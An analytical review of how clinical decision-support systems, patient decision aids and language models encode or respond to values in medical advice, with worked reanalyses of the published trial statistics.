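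This is good evidence that pathologists used Intellipath but little evidence that they endorsed its utilities, because Pathfinder's utilities affected only its suggestions about what to look at next. If Intellipath worked the same way, a pathologist could find the suggestions helpful for years without learning that they depended partly on how much one man would pay to avoid two weeks of antibiotics.

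The group obtained a grant from the US National Institutes of Health to find out whether pathologists made better diagnoses with the program. According to the summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the group proposed a randomised trial with general pathologists at several centres and a study of their attitudes to computer advice. One publication listed under the grant, *Evaluation of an Expert System on Lymph Node Pathology* (Nathwani and colleagues, 1997), compares pathologists with and without Pathfinder.

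The study used slides from 30 lymph-node biopsies, each with a diagnosis that two experts had agreed on. Nineteen pathologists took part. Ten diagnosed the first 15 slides with Pathfinder while the other nine worked without it, and the groups switched for the remaining 15.

| Group | Correct on the first 15 slides | Correct on the other 15 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pathologists who began with Pathfinder | 35% (with Pathfinder) | 37% (without) |
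| Nine pathologists who began without it | 27% (without) | 44% (with Pathfinder) |

Overall, the pathologists were right 40 per cent of the time with the program and 32 per cent without it, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (P = 0.02). Part of the second group's rise from 27 to 44 per cent probably had another cause. If Pathfinder adds e percentage points, and easier slides or practice add x in the second test, then e + x = 17 for the group that gained the program and x − e = 2 for the group that lost it. This gives 7.5 points for Pathfinder and 9.5 for everything else. Pathologists who began with the program may have remembered some of what they learned from it, in which case its true effect was somewhat larger.

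The comparison may be all that came of the planned trial. Its abstract mentions neither random assignment nor several centres, so it does not establish that the researchers carried out the trial they had proposed. If assignment was not random, the ten who started with Pathfinder could have been better pathologists. This is somewhat less likely because the two groups swapped, and each did better than the other when it had the program.

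Even with Pathfinder's help, the pathologists in 1997 misdiagnosed three slides in five. Pathfinder had matched Nathwani's diagnosis in 50 of the 53 recorded cases that Heckerman and Nathwani tested, but in those cases he and the program worked from the same list of findings. The pathologists in 1997 had to recognise the findings themselves. Given a set of findings, Pathfinder reached logical diagnoses significantly more often than they did, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in recognising what was on the slide. The program also helped somewhat with recognition, since pathologists who used it reported fewer combinations of features that fit no disease.

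Nathwani's utilities could have affected how many diagnoses were correct by changing which features the pathologists examined, but counting correct diagnoses could not test whether his utilities were reasonable.

Some pathologists did not accept that utilities belonged in diagnosis. In a critique of a Bayesian expert system for lymph-node pathology, Diamond, Mishka and colleagues reported that such programs typically ranked the correct disease first in only 60 to 70 per cent of cases. They argued that diagnosis is problem-solving and that probabilistic reasoning is better suited to choosing a treatment. Pathfinder's builders held that naming a disease is already a decision, because a surgeon acts on the diagnosis.

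Diamond's group has a point as long as the pathologist can keep looking, since another stain or a second opinion may decide the diagnosis. But sometimes two diseases are still possible when no more evidence is available, and somebody has to act on one of them. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because Pathfinder withheld its recommended diagnosis and left the choice of treatment to other people, and Diamond's group thought the chances should be weighed at roughly that stage.

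### Jaundice treatment in one hospital

IctNeo, the system for newborn jaundice, recommended treatments using weights that three doctors had set. Gómez and colleagues report that building and using it profoundly changed daily practice at their hospital in Madrid. Doctors there had performed no exchange transfusions in the previous three years, and babies were going home sooner.

Avoiding a transfusion benefits a baby who does not need one, but the operation may already have been rare at this hospital. If doctors had been performing one a year on average, three years without any would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. At one every two years, it would happen about 22 per cent of the time. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on the earlier rate, which the paper's abstract does not give.

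A before-and-after comparison at one hospital cannot separate the system's effect from that of other changes. Better lamps, new staff or a general move towards milder treatment could also have reduced transfusions. The hospital had asked for help with jaundice because it was already dissatisfied with its practice, and it might have improved without the system. Data from a second hospital that did not use the system would have given some idea of how much practice was changing anyway.

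The doctors also came to see jaundice as a much harder problem than they had thought. That alone could have changed how they treated it, whatever the utilities were.

To test the weights, the hospital would have had to compare IctNeo with a version that used different ones, such as one that counted injuries far more heavily than cost. Measures such as length of stay would be a poor guide in that comparison. The published utility function rewards short stays because they cost less and reduce the risks of being in hospital, so any program that followed it well would shorten them. A parent who cared mainly about brain damage would want to know whether any babies had gone home too early.

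Gómez and colleagues also compared the system's proposals with the treatment babies had received. They found that doctors who were not experts in jaundice tended to treat for longer than experts would. They interpret this as unnecessary treatment caused by inexperience, which is probably right in many cases. But a junior doctor may also keep a baby under the lamps for another day because he fears bilirubin injury, or being blamed for it, more than the experts do. That doctor differs from the experts in values as well as knowledge, and the length of treatment alone does not show which difference is responsible.

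### Antibiotic advice on hospital wards

TREAT, a program that advises on antibiotics for hospital patients, underwent a stronger test. Its Bayesian network links symptoms and signs to likely bacteria and to the drugs that work against them. It mainly helps with empirical treatment, which a doctor starts before the laboratory identifies the cause of an infection.

*Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Bayesian networks in severe infection, describes the trial, which covered 2,326 patients at several hospitals. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that whole wards were randomly assigned to use the program or not. This prevents what a doctor learns from the program about one patient from affecting how he treats another patient in the comparison group.

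According to *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 73 per cent of patients on the wards with TREAT received appropriate empirical treatment, compared with 64 per cent on the other wards, a difference of about one patient in 11. In a direct comparison, the program recommended an appropriate drug for 70 per cent of patients, while physicians prescribed one for 57 per cent.

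Leibovici, Kariv and Paul (2013), in *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT*, add that the trial shortened hospital stays and reduced the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria. The trial was too small to show a significant difference in deaths at one month, so they followed the 1,683 patients from one of the hospitals for six months.

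| Patients compared | Survival with TREAT | Survival in the control group | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, whether or not doctors followed the advice | 74% | 71% | 0.2 |
| Patients whose treatment followed the advice | 77% | 71% | 0.04 |
| Everyone with a documented bacterial infection | 71% | 68% | 0.1 |
| Patients with such an infection whose treatment followed the advice | 74% | 68% | 0.04 |

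The significant results come from less trustworthy comparisons, which count only the TREAT patients whose doctors accepted the advice. Wards were assigned to TREAT at random, but doctors chose when to follow it. If they tended to override it for the sickest patients, the patients whose treatment followed the advice would have survived more often even if the advice was worthless. In the whole TREAT group, 74 per cent survived, compared with 77 per cent of those whose treatment followed the advice, so survival among the rest must have been below 74 per cent. Either bad prescribing or worse illness could explain that. The comparisons that include all patients avoid this problem, and they suggest a benefit but don't establish one.

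The measure of appropriate treatment mostly tests whether TREAT's probabilities were right. Two drugs may both kill the bacteria but differ in price, side effects and how much resistance they encourage. A program that assigned value only to killing the bacteria would recommend the broadest drug for everyone. On the TREAT wards, doctors covered more infections with fewer broad-spectrum drugs.

That restraint involves a value judgement. Holding back broad-spectrum drugs slows the spread of resistance, which mainly benefits later patients. Pathfinder's utilities left out such benefits. A hospital has good reason to include them, but a frightened patient with a severe infection might want the broadest drug available. The trial's measures could not show whether patients agreed with the choice made for them.

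Later research has used similar measures. *Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing* (Hatton, Quarton and colleagues, 2025) examines how such software affects prescribing and patients' outcomes. The review of Bayesian networks still calls their use in guiding treatment "an emerging field" and names TREAT as one of its pioneers.

### The standard gamble in a doctor's consultation

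The systems described so far used other people's utilities to guide the patient's care. A patient decision aid can instead elicit the patient's own utilities and calculate advice from them. A group in Newcastle built one to help patients with atrial fibrillation choose between warfarin and aspirin.

Kaner, Heaven and colleagues (2007), in *Medical communication and technology*, describe the randomised trial as it began, with three groups:

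- Patients in the guidelines group received advice from a doctor who used paper guidelines.
- Patients in the second group saw their own risks and benefits on a computer and discussed them with the doctor.
- Patients in the third group also answered standard-gamble questions, and the computer used their utilities to calculate the better treatment.

The paper guidelines came from the same decision analysis as the computer's advice, so they too must have depended on somebody's utilities, though not the individual patient's. The trial could therefore have shown what difference it makes to use the patient's own utilities instead of generic ones, but it did not, because patients had difficulty understanding the standard gamble and the researchers stopped the third group early.

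Kaner and colleagues filmed 29 of the first 31 consultations, eight of them in the standard-gamble group. The median consultation in that group lasted 44 minutes, compared with 31 for patients who saw only their risks and 21 for those in the guidelines group. The gamble typically took about 35 per cent of the time, or roughly 15 minutes, while an ordinary consultation in general practice lasts about ten.

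Each group had a different doctor, so the doctors' habits may explain some of the difference in consultation length. But the consultations did not get shorter as the doctors gained experience. A method that takes a quarter of an hour for one part of one decision would be hard to fit into routine care, even for a doctor who knew it well.

Kaner and colleagues also counted the remarks made in the ten minutes before each decision. Doctors made 64 per cent of them in the standard-gamble group and 60 per cent in the guidelines group, a difference that was not significant. Asking patients for their utilities had apparently not increased their share of the final discussion. Twenty-four of the 29 patients were already taking warfarin, so most were deciding whether to continue a treatment they knew, and may have been inclined to defend it.

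*A patient decision aid to support shared decision-making on anti-thrombotic treatment* (Thomson, Eccles and colleagues, 2007) reported the trial with two groups. The trial mainly aimed to test whether the computerised aid reduced decisional conflict, which is how uncertain, uninformed or unsupported a person feels when making a choice. Without the standard-gamble group, it could test how well a computer presents risks, but not whether people accept advice calculated from their own utilities.

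The failure of the third group shows that a common way of measuring preferences was too hard for many of the people it was meant for, whose median age was 72. These patients may still have had preferences about strokes and bleeding. This matters for every program that relies on such numbers, because patients who misunderstand a gamble can still answer it, and the program will calculate a treatment from their answers anyway.

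*Systematic Review of Patient Decision Aids for Stroke Prevention Therapy* traces these aids back to an audio booklet tested in 1999 and notes that newer anticoagulants now offer an alternative to warfarin. Patients who disliked warfarin because of its regular blood tests may feel differently about a drug that does not require them, so their utilities would have to be elicited again.

More recent work uses tasks that are less demanding for patients. *A Web-Based Tool to Perform a Values Clarification for Stroke Prevention* (Dorsch, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a visual display combined with a values clarification changed people's understanding of the trade-off between strokes and bleeding. A values clarification is an exercise that helps people work out what matters to them. This approach avoids gambles that patients cannot understand, but better understanding of the trade-off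 does not show whether people would then endorse a calculated recommendation.

### Ratings for birth after a caesarean

The largest trial in this group tested calculated advice with women who were pregnant again after a caesarean. Most could plan either a vaginal birth or another caesarean. A vaginal birth avoids surgery if it goes well, but labour may tear the scar in the womb or end in an emergency caesarean.

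Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues (2007), in *Two decision aids for mode of delivery among women with previous caesarean*, randomly assigned 742 women at four maternity units in England and Scotland to one of three groups. One group received usual care alone, the second also used a computer program that described the possible outcomes and gave their probabilities, and the third received usual care and a decision analysis.

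In the analysis described in *The DiAMOND trial protocol* (Montgomery 2004), each woman read descriptions of what could happen to her and the baby, and gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1 by marking a line. The computer combined her values with stored probabilities, which she did not see, calculated the expected utility of each plan, and printed the better one as her "preferred option".

The first of the researchers' two main measures was decisional conflict, scored on a 100-point scale from a 16-item questionnaire. *The effectiveness of decision aids for pregnancy related decision-making in women*, a systematic review, reports a reduction of 4.20 points for the analysis tool (confidence interval 1.54 to 6.88). The effect is probably real but small. Montgomery's protocol gives 5.25 to 7.5 points as a difference large enough to separate people who make a decision from those who delay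 or remain unsure.

The second measure was how the women gave birth. *Two decision aids for mode of delivery among women with previous caesarean* reports vaginal births for 37 per cent of the decision-analysis group and 30 per cent of the usual-care group. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.42, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 2.14. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so chance could explain the result. The researchers had planned the trial to detect ratios of 2.1 or more, so it could easily have missed a real effect of 1.42.

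The information program had no such effect on births, so something in the decision analysis, possibly its recommendation, may have moved women towards vaginal birth. But the information group received no recommendation and saw the probabilities, which the decision-analysis group did not see, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

Having women mark a line may also have influenced the advice. People often place mild harms much lower on such a line than their choices would justify. The next table uses invented figures to show how this could affect the advice for one woman.

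| Outcome | Chance with a planned caesarean | Chance with a planned vaginal birth | Her rating on the line | Her utility by standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaginal birth without problems | 0% | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| Planned caesarean | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| Emergency caesarean | 0% | 29% | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| Serious injury to her or the baby | 0% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With her ratings, a planned vaginal birth has an expected utility of 0.875 and a planned caesarean 0.80. With her answers to the standard gamble, the caesarean is better, at 0.999 against about 0.992, although she ranks the four outcomes in the same order both times. If the program uses her rating of 0.80 for a planned caesarean as a utility, it implies that she would accept a 20 per cent risk of death to avoid the operation, which hardly any woman would. The rating makes the ordinary burden of surgery so large that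 the small chance of a disaster doesn't affect which birth the program favours.

If many women rated caesareans in this way, the program would have recommended too many vaginal births, and the scale would account for some of the difference between 37 and 30 per cent. The trial's conclusion that decision analysis "might substantially affect national rates of caesarean section" would then be less encouraging. The researchers were not trying to promote either kind of birth, so a change in the rate is an improvement only if more women get what they want.

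A woman who plans a vaginal birth may have an emergency caesarean, so the method of birth is an imperfect measure of choice. The protocol therefore also counted attempts at vaginal birth. Researchers planned to interview about 30 women from the two computer groups and to ask those who had received a recommendation how it compared with what they had wanted before. The protocol's main and secondary measures did not include agreement between the printed recommendation and the woman's own plan.

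Women in the pilot study, *Decision-making about mode of delivery after previous caesarean section* (2007), generally saw the decision aids as a welcome addition to antenatal care. But they may have welcomed using a laptop at home with a patient researcher and still ignored the printout.

The systematic review includes two later trials for women with one previous caesarean. In 2014, Eden and colleagues tested an interactive aid in English and Spanish, and the average reduction in decisional conflict was 3.40 points. The review gives a confidence interval from −8.49 to −1.69, but the second limit is almost certainly +1.69, because the estimate should lie midway between the limits. That would make the result compatible with no effect. In 2019, Wise and colleagues tested a paper booklet in New Zealand and measured whether women kept to their preferred method of birth. This outcome is closer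 to what a patient would care about, but a booklet cannot calculate advice from her utilities.

### When a patient rejects advice based on her own answers

Suppose the woman in the example reads her printout, which recommends a vaginal birth, and then books a caesarean. She seems to be disagreeing with herself, because the program used her own values.

A decision analyst may conclude that the woman's choice is a mistake. She may have combined the probabilities incorrectly, or greatly overestimate the risk of a torn womb because a friend told her about one. She may also be influenced by how a midwife described the risk, as patients and physicians in McNeil's experiment were influenced by whether outcomes were given as survival or death rates. On this view, the calculation represents her values better than her choice does, and a good doctor would explain the result again before accepting her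 decision.

The same rejection can be evidence that the program has her utilities wrong, as it does here because the rating scale exaggerated how much she minded surgery. Other women might reject the advice because the list of outcomes left out something they cared about, such as knowing the date of the birth in advance or avoiding a repeat of a terrifying labour. Some may have had no settled preference to measure. In interviews reported in *Decision making about mode of delivery among pregnant women* (2007), women who had had a caesarean usually had no firm ideas about the next birth. They wanted guidance from medical staff, and some were unhappy about being responsible for the choice.

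Even a good calculation will be wrong in many of the cases where the patient disagrees with it. Suppose the calculation identifies the option she would choose after full reflection 80 per cent of the time, her unaided judgement does so 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 decisions between two options, they disagree 38 times on average. The calculation is right in 24 of those cases and the patient in 14, so she is right in 37 per cent of the disagreements. If the calculation identifies the right option only 60 per cent of the time, she is right in 61 per cent of them.

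These percentages are hard to measure, but a doctor can investigate why a particular patient rejected the advice, starting by showing her the probabilities. If she had believed that one labour in ten ends in a torn womb and changes her mind on learning the true figure, the disagreement was about the probability rather than her values. The women in the caesarean trial would have found this check difficult because the program did not show them the probabilities. A woman who disliked her printout could not tell whether it depended on her answers about surgery or on a probability she had never seen.

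If she still disagrees, the doctor can find the answer that most affects the recommendation and ask her about it in plain terms, such as "Would you really accept a one-in-five chance of dying to avoid a planned caesarean?" If she says no, the utility should change, and the advice may change with it. If she stands by every answer and still wants the caesarean, the most likely explanation is that the model has left something out.

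A clinician's rejection of the advice has more possible causes, since the utilities are usually someone else's. *Are Residents' Decisions Influenced More by a Decision Aid* (Medow, Arkes and Shaffer, 2010) suggests that physicians may be reluctant to use decision aids because they do not believe the advice. A doctor on a TREAT ward who overrode the program might have doubted its probabilities, had information about the patient that the program lacked, or given resistance less weight than the program did. The prescription would look the same in each case, so a hospital that wants to learn from overrides has to ask doctors for their reasons at the time.

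Analysts can take either reading too far. If they treat every rejection as the patient's error, no patient can show them that the utilities are wrong. If they adjust the utilities after every rejection until the program recommends what the patient already wanted, it can no longer help someone who has misjudged a risk. Gorry had objected to similar tuning in 1972. The sensible course is to change a utility only when the patient sees what her answer implies and says she did not mean it.

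## Inferring values from the choices of clinicians and language models

A woman who books a caesarean after reading advice to plan a vaginal birth reveals something about her values without giving a number. Some researchers rely entirely on such evidence. Instead of asking directly about utilities, they collect many choices and calculate which priorities would explain them. This suits doctors who find it hard to say how bad an outcome is. It is also one of the few methods that work on language models, which answer in prose and contain no readable table of utilities.

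### Surgery or comfort care for a premature baby

The discrete choice experiments on anticoagulants varied the risks of a treatment, but researchers can also vary the patient's features to estimate how much each one affects doctors' advice. *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis* (van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues, 2023) did this for a disease that destroys the bowel of premature babies. About one affected baby in three needs an emergency operation. Up to half of those babies die around the time of surgery, and more than three-quarters have lasting problems. Doctors therefore have to advise parents on whether the baby should have surgery or be given comfort care until it dies.

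Two neonatologists and two paediatric surgeons chose 14 factors that might matter, each with two to four levels. A brain scan, for example, could indicate a poor, intermediate or good prognosis. The researchers invited 109 specialists from all the Dutch centres that treat such babies, and 62 took part. Each judged 35 hypothetical babies, whose features the researchers combined to make each answer as informative as possible.

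The model that they fitted to the answers is a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −6.18 + Σ_i β_i · x_i

Here p is the probability that a randomly chosen expert would advise surgery, x_i is the number of steps factor i is above its lowest level, and β_i is the weight of one step. The last column of the table shows each weight multiplied by the number of steps, as a share of the total.

| Factor | Weight of one step | Steps | Share of total |
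|---|---|---|---|
| Prognosis from the brain scan | 1.40 | 2 | 20% |
| Birth weight | 0.58 | 3 | 13% |
| Stability of the circulation | 0.76 | 2 | 11% |
| Length of pregnancy | 0.45 | 3 | 10% |
| Other conditions present from birth | 0.69 | 2 | 10% |
| Parents' preference | 0.65 | 2 | 9% |
| Lung function | 0.36 | 2 | 5% |
| Lack of oxygen around birth | 0.32 | 2 | 5% |
| Oxygen level in the brain | 0.31 | 2 | 5% |
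| Complications before the disease | 0.30 | 2 | 4% |
| Age since birth | 0.22 | 2 | 3% |
| Parents' estimated ability to give care (not significant) | 0.15 | 2 | 2% |
| Sex (not significant) | 0.17 | 1 | 1% |
| Growth since birth (not significant) | 0.08 | 2 | 1% |

By these weights, one step on the scan moved the experts about as much as a complete reversal of the parents' wishes. Suppose that half the experts would advise surgery for a baby whose parents prefer comfort care. If the parents wanted surgery instead, the left-hand side would rise by 2 × 0.65 = 1.30, and 79 per cent of the experts would advise it. If the parents still preferred comfort care but the scan was one step better, the share would rise from half to 80 per cent.

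Surgeons advised surgery in 62 per cent of their answers and neonatologists in 57 per cent. Treating all 2,030 answers as independent gives the reported significance level of 0.03, but the answers came from only 58 people, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than that figure suggests. Only the weight for circulation differed significantly between the specialties, at 1.29 for surgeons and 0.67 for neonatologists (p = 0.008). With 14 weights to compare, chance alone would produce at least one p-value this low in about one study in ten.

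Among the four centres with the most participants, the share of answers in favour of surgery ranged from 53 to 63 per cent. Van Varsseveld and colleagues caution that one or a few people could account for these differences. The scan had the largest weight in all four centres, though birth weight equalled it in one.

On average, the model's predictions were within 5.8 percentage points of the experts' answers. That is a good fit, but the researchers had used the same answers to set the weights, and nobody had yet compared the predictions with decisions about real babies. Three of the study's six authors are associated with Councyl, the company that sells the method. In 2023, Councyl and the Groningen hospital that led the study invited specialists to a further experiment that would compare cultures, according to ESPR's *Invitation to participate in choice experiment about surgical NEC* (2023).

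### What a weight contains

The weights in the table may reflect the Dutch specialists' beliefs, values or habits. A doctor may give the brain scan a large weight because she thinks a bad scan makes severe disability very likely, because she thinks severe disability is very bad for the child, or because her department has never operated after a bad scan. All three reasons produce the same answers, so we can't tell from the table which one applies.

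A simplified example shows why choices cannot separate an expert's probability estimates from her utilities. Suppose that the effect of a bad scan on her advice is how much she thinks it raises the probability of severe disability, multiplied by how much utility she thinks the child loses by being disabled.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the probability of severe disability | 0.80 | 0.40 |
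| Loss of utility from severe disability | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effect on the advice | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effect if new research shows that the rise is only 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The two experts would give the same advice about all 35 babies, so no statistical method could tell them apart. But they disagree about medicine and about the value of a disabled life, and after the new research the scan should matter twice as much to B as to A. If a program had stored only their common weight of 0.20, updating it would require asking them again.

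The weight on the parents' preference has the same problem. It could reflect respect for the parents' right to decide, or a belief that a child does better with parents who wanted the operation. Van Varsseveld and colleagues suggest something close to the second when they write that the parents' desire for treatment reflects the prospects for the child's future care. They say surgeons pay more attention to circulation because they think more about whether the baby will survive the operation, while neonatologists think more about long-term disability. That may be a difference in values, but surgeons may also know more about what happens to unstable babies on the operating table.

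The weights also depend on how consistently people answer. Someone who often judges similar cases differently will have smaller weights on everything than a more consistent colleague with the same priorities. Comparing ratios of weights is therefore safer. The surgeons' weight for circulation was 0.81 times their weight for the scan, while the neonatologists' was 0.47 times, so consistency alone does not explain the difference between the groups.

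Researchers can separate beliefs from values by adding information or assumptions. They can state the probability of each outcome in every scenario, as the choice experiments on anticoagulants did, or ask the experts for those probabilities separately. They can also assume that all specialists hold the same beliefs. The Dutch group deliberately used loose descriptions such as "good prognosis", because doctors form such overall impressions in practice and the group wanted to capture subjective moral judgement. This made the cases realistic, but left each expert to decide what a good prognosis meant. The resulting model mixes beliefs with values, and the group accurately describes it as capturing "medical expertise, norms and values".

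Parents might weigh the same factors differently. *Key factors in parental end-of-life decision making for surgical necrotizing enterocolitis* describes how researchers asked three panels of Dutch parents which factors they would put first, as a step towards a tool for making this decision.

### The same boy, seen by a doctor and an insurer

Language models give medical advice without anyone having stated a utility function for them, but their advice still has to favour some outcomes over others. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) drew doctors' attention to this in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes an example presented by Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors. A short boy has low levels of growth hormone and no clear disease to explain them. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended growth hormone when a researcher told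 it to assess the case as a paediatric endocrinologist, but produced a scientific argument for refusing the treatment when told to take the view of a health insurer's representative.

The patient and the evidence were the same both times, so the assigned role must have changed the advice. This does not show which values the model applies when nobody assigns a role. A doctor could also argue the insurer's case if asked, and we would not conclude that she had no views of her own. To find a model's usual priorities, researchers have to give it many cases while keeping the role the same.

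### When the patient says what she wants

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, kept the role constant and varied the patient's wishes. He gave four language models two cases based on the notes of American Medicaid patients, one with cancer and one with chest discomfort. Each case appeared once with no stated preference and 12 times with a sentence in which the patient expressed one, such as wanting the safest option or the longest possible life. Each model made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

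Basu decided in advance whether the rating should rise or fall for eight of the 12 sentences. For example, a patient who accepts more risk should get more aggressive advice.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference (heart case, cancer case) | Average change in rating | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4, 3 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2, 2 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
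| Gemini 3 Pro | 2, 2 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3, 3 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

All four models reported taking account of the patient's values every time. Basu contrasts this with how little their recommendations changed, giving the change as 3 to 7 per cent of the maximum. The scale allows a change of at most 4 points, so the correct range is 13 to 27 per cent. The smaller figures appear to come from dividing by 4 twice.

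Even 27 per cent understates the response. A model that starts at 3 can move only 2 points either way, and four of the 12 sentences gave no reason to change the rating. A model that went to the end of the scale for each of the other eight would move an average of 1.33 points over all 12, whatever its starting point. DeepSeek-R1's average of 1.1 is not far below that. The other three models moved about half of the 1.33 points, which might be sensible for a patient with a mild preference.

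Some of the advice that stayed the same may also have been good advice. If the best treatment for chest discomfort is cheap, a patient who says that cost is no concern has given no reason to change it. The more worrying result is that a model's statement that it had considered the patient's wishes did not indicate whether the advice had changed. The instructions required the models to include those wishes in their reasoning, so such a statement was nearly guaranteed.

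Basu then tried six revisions to GPT-5.2's instructions on the heart case. Telling it to score every treatment against several criteria and telling it to report its own default values each raised the number of changes in the expected direction from four to five out of eight. Telling it to list the patient's values first slightly reduced the average change. None of these effects was statistically significant.

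The study is a pilot with two cases and one answer to each question. The models also rated their own recommendations, so GPT-5.2 and Claude might have recommended the same test for chest discomfort but rated it 4 and 2, respectively. Ratings from doctors who did not know which model had made each recommendation would have shown whether this happened, and Basu plans a larger study with such a panel.

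### Fifty dilemmas, 12 models and 25 physicians

A larger experiment also inferred values from choices, much as the Dutch study did. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 110 cases with the help of a language model, of which 50 remained after physicians reviewed them. Each case offers two reasonable recommendations that favour different principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Holding the patient is labelled as promoting beneficence and nonmaleficence and violating autonomy and justice.

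The researchers asked 12 models about each case ten times, without showing them the labels, and 25 American physicians once. They then fitted the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A·Δ_A + w_B·Δ_B + w_N·Δ_N + w_J·Δ_J

where p is the probability of choosing the first option. An option scores +1 for a principle it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise, and each Δ is the first option's score minus the second's. The weights w show how strongly each principle predicts the choices.

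The physicians often disagreed, splitting about as evenly as 18 to 7 in the median case. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of the cases, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. A patient who doubts one doctor's advice may well get a different answer from another doctor, but asking the same model again would usually produce the same answer. A hospital that adopted a single model would therefore be applying one set of priorities to everyone, as Pathfinder's builders did with one man's utilities.

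The models' priorities differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the panel's combined priorities than most physicians were. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy 6.1 to 12.8 per cent of the total weight, compared with the panel's 43.7 per cent.

Those percentages exaggerate the gap in behaviour, because the formula that turns the weights into shares magnifies small differences. When one option is a single step better for autonomy and the other is a single step better for another principle, a decision-maker with a 43.7 per cent share for autonomy would choose the first option about 56 per cent of the time, and one with a 6.1 per cent share would choose it about 39 per cent of the time. These estimates assume that the other three principles split the remaining share equally. The difference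 still matters for patients whose wishes conflict with what a doctor thinks best.

Chandak and colleagues used three of the models to test whether the choices depended on wording. Repeating the original questions changed 3 per cent of the decisions. Rephrasing the sentences that expressed values changed fewer than 9 per cent, even when the researchers replaced every word, while reversing the meaning of those sentences changed 23 per cent. The choices are therefore fairly robust to phrasing, and these models seem less sensitive to it than the patients and physicians who preferred surgery when McNeil's group described survival instead of death. The comparison is loose, though, because Chandak's group reworded statements of values and McNeil's group changed how outcomes were described.

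The interpretation of the choices was much less stable. If a model always lets the psychiatric patient go, that choice can count towards autonomy or justice in the formula, depending on how this case and the others are labelled. Eight physicians labelled the cases again without seeing the original labels, and any two agreed only 59 per cent of the time. With the new labels and the same choices, the most important principle stayed the same for six of the 12 models, and the full order of the four principles stayed the same for only two. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed much less. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-5.2's choices differed from this panel's, but weak evidence about which principle carries the most weight in any particular model's choices.

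Here too, the inferred values partly reflect beliefs. A model may recommend holding the psychiatric patient because its training leads it to assign a high probability to suicide, and the formula will count this as giving little weight to autonomy. The panel was also a convenience sample of physicians, mostly from academic hospitals, and included no patients. A model's priorities may therefore be close to the panel's without being close to a patient's.

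### Should the patient's values change the ranking?

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall had argued in 2019 that a system which ranks treatments should let each patient's values alter the ranking. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which oncologists at a New York cancer centre had trained. It sorted cancer treatments into those it recommended, those to consider and those it did not recommend. Her argument has five steps:

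1. The best treatment depends on what a patient values as well as on the clinical facts, so two patients with the same cancer may need different treatments.
2. Respect for patients' autonomy therefore requires that their own values shape the ranking of their options.
3. Watson ranks treatments by disease-free survival, which is one particular goal, and the patient has not chosen it.
4. The ranking does not look like a value judgement, so doctors and patients may take it for the correct answer.
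5. Discussing the patient's values after the list appears does not repair this, because she can then only react to an order based on someone else's goal.

McDougall concluded that such systems could bring back paternalism unless their designers made them "value-flexible". A patient with advanced cancer who preferred comfort to a longer life should see a different list from one who wanted to live as long as possible.

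In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci made three objections to McDougall's argument. The first was that Watson is machine learning, not artificial intelligence, and that calling it artificial intelligence makes it sound more threatening than it is. This does not answer McDougall's argument, because a list ordered by survival affects a patient the same way whatever the software is called.

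His second objection was that machine learning is especially good at personalising care and could take account of patients' varied values better than an overworked oncologist. But McDougall had claimed only that Watson ignored patients' values and that designers should change this, not that such systems must ignore them. The two seem to agree about what a good system would do.

The third objection, that Watson only advises while the doctor and patient decide, is more serious. Doctors have always presented options in some order of preference, and patients can reject the first one. But people pay for advice because it influences decisions. In a later chapter, *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) accept that Watson supports the decision partly by producing a solution itself, and that its uses range from a small influence to full control. A tired doctor with a full waiting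 room may give Watson more control without noticing.

Di Nucci ended by worrying that including the patient's point of view in the calculation might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. The worry about opacity is reasonable, since a doctor who sees only the final list cannot tell whether a treatment came first because it works or because the patient dislikes hospitals. Decision-theoretic systems can avoid this problem by displaying the probabilities separately from the values. But a ranking by disease-free survival was never purely medical, because someone had to decide that survival without disease mattered more than comfort.

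McDougall (2019) replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that she was not predicting a technological disaster, and repeated that such systems bring both risks and opportunities. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, proposed settling part of the dispute by experiment. Researchers could measure whether patients end up with treatments that match their values, as studies of patient decision aids already do.

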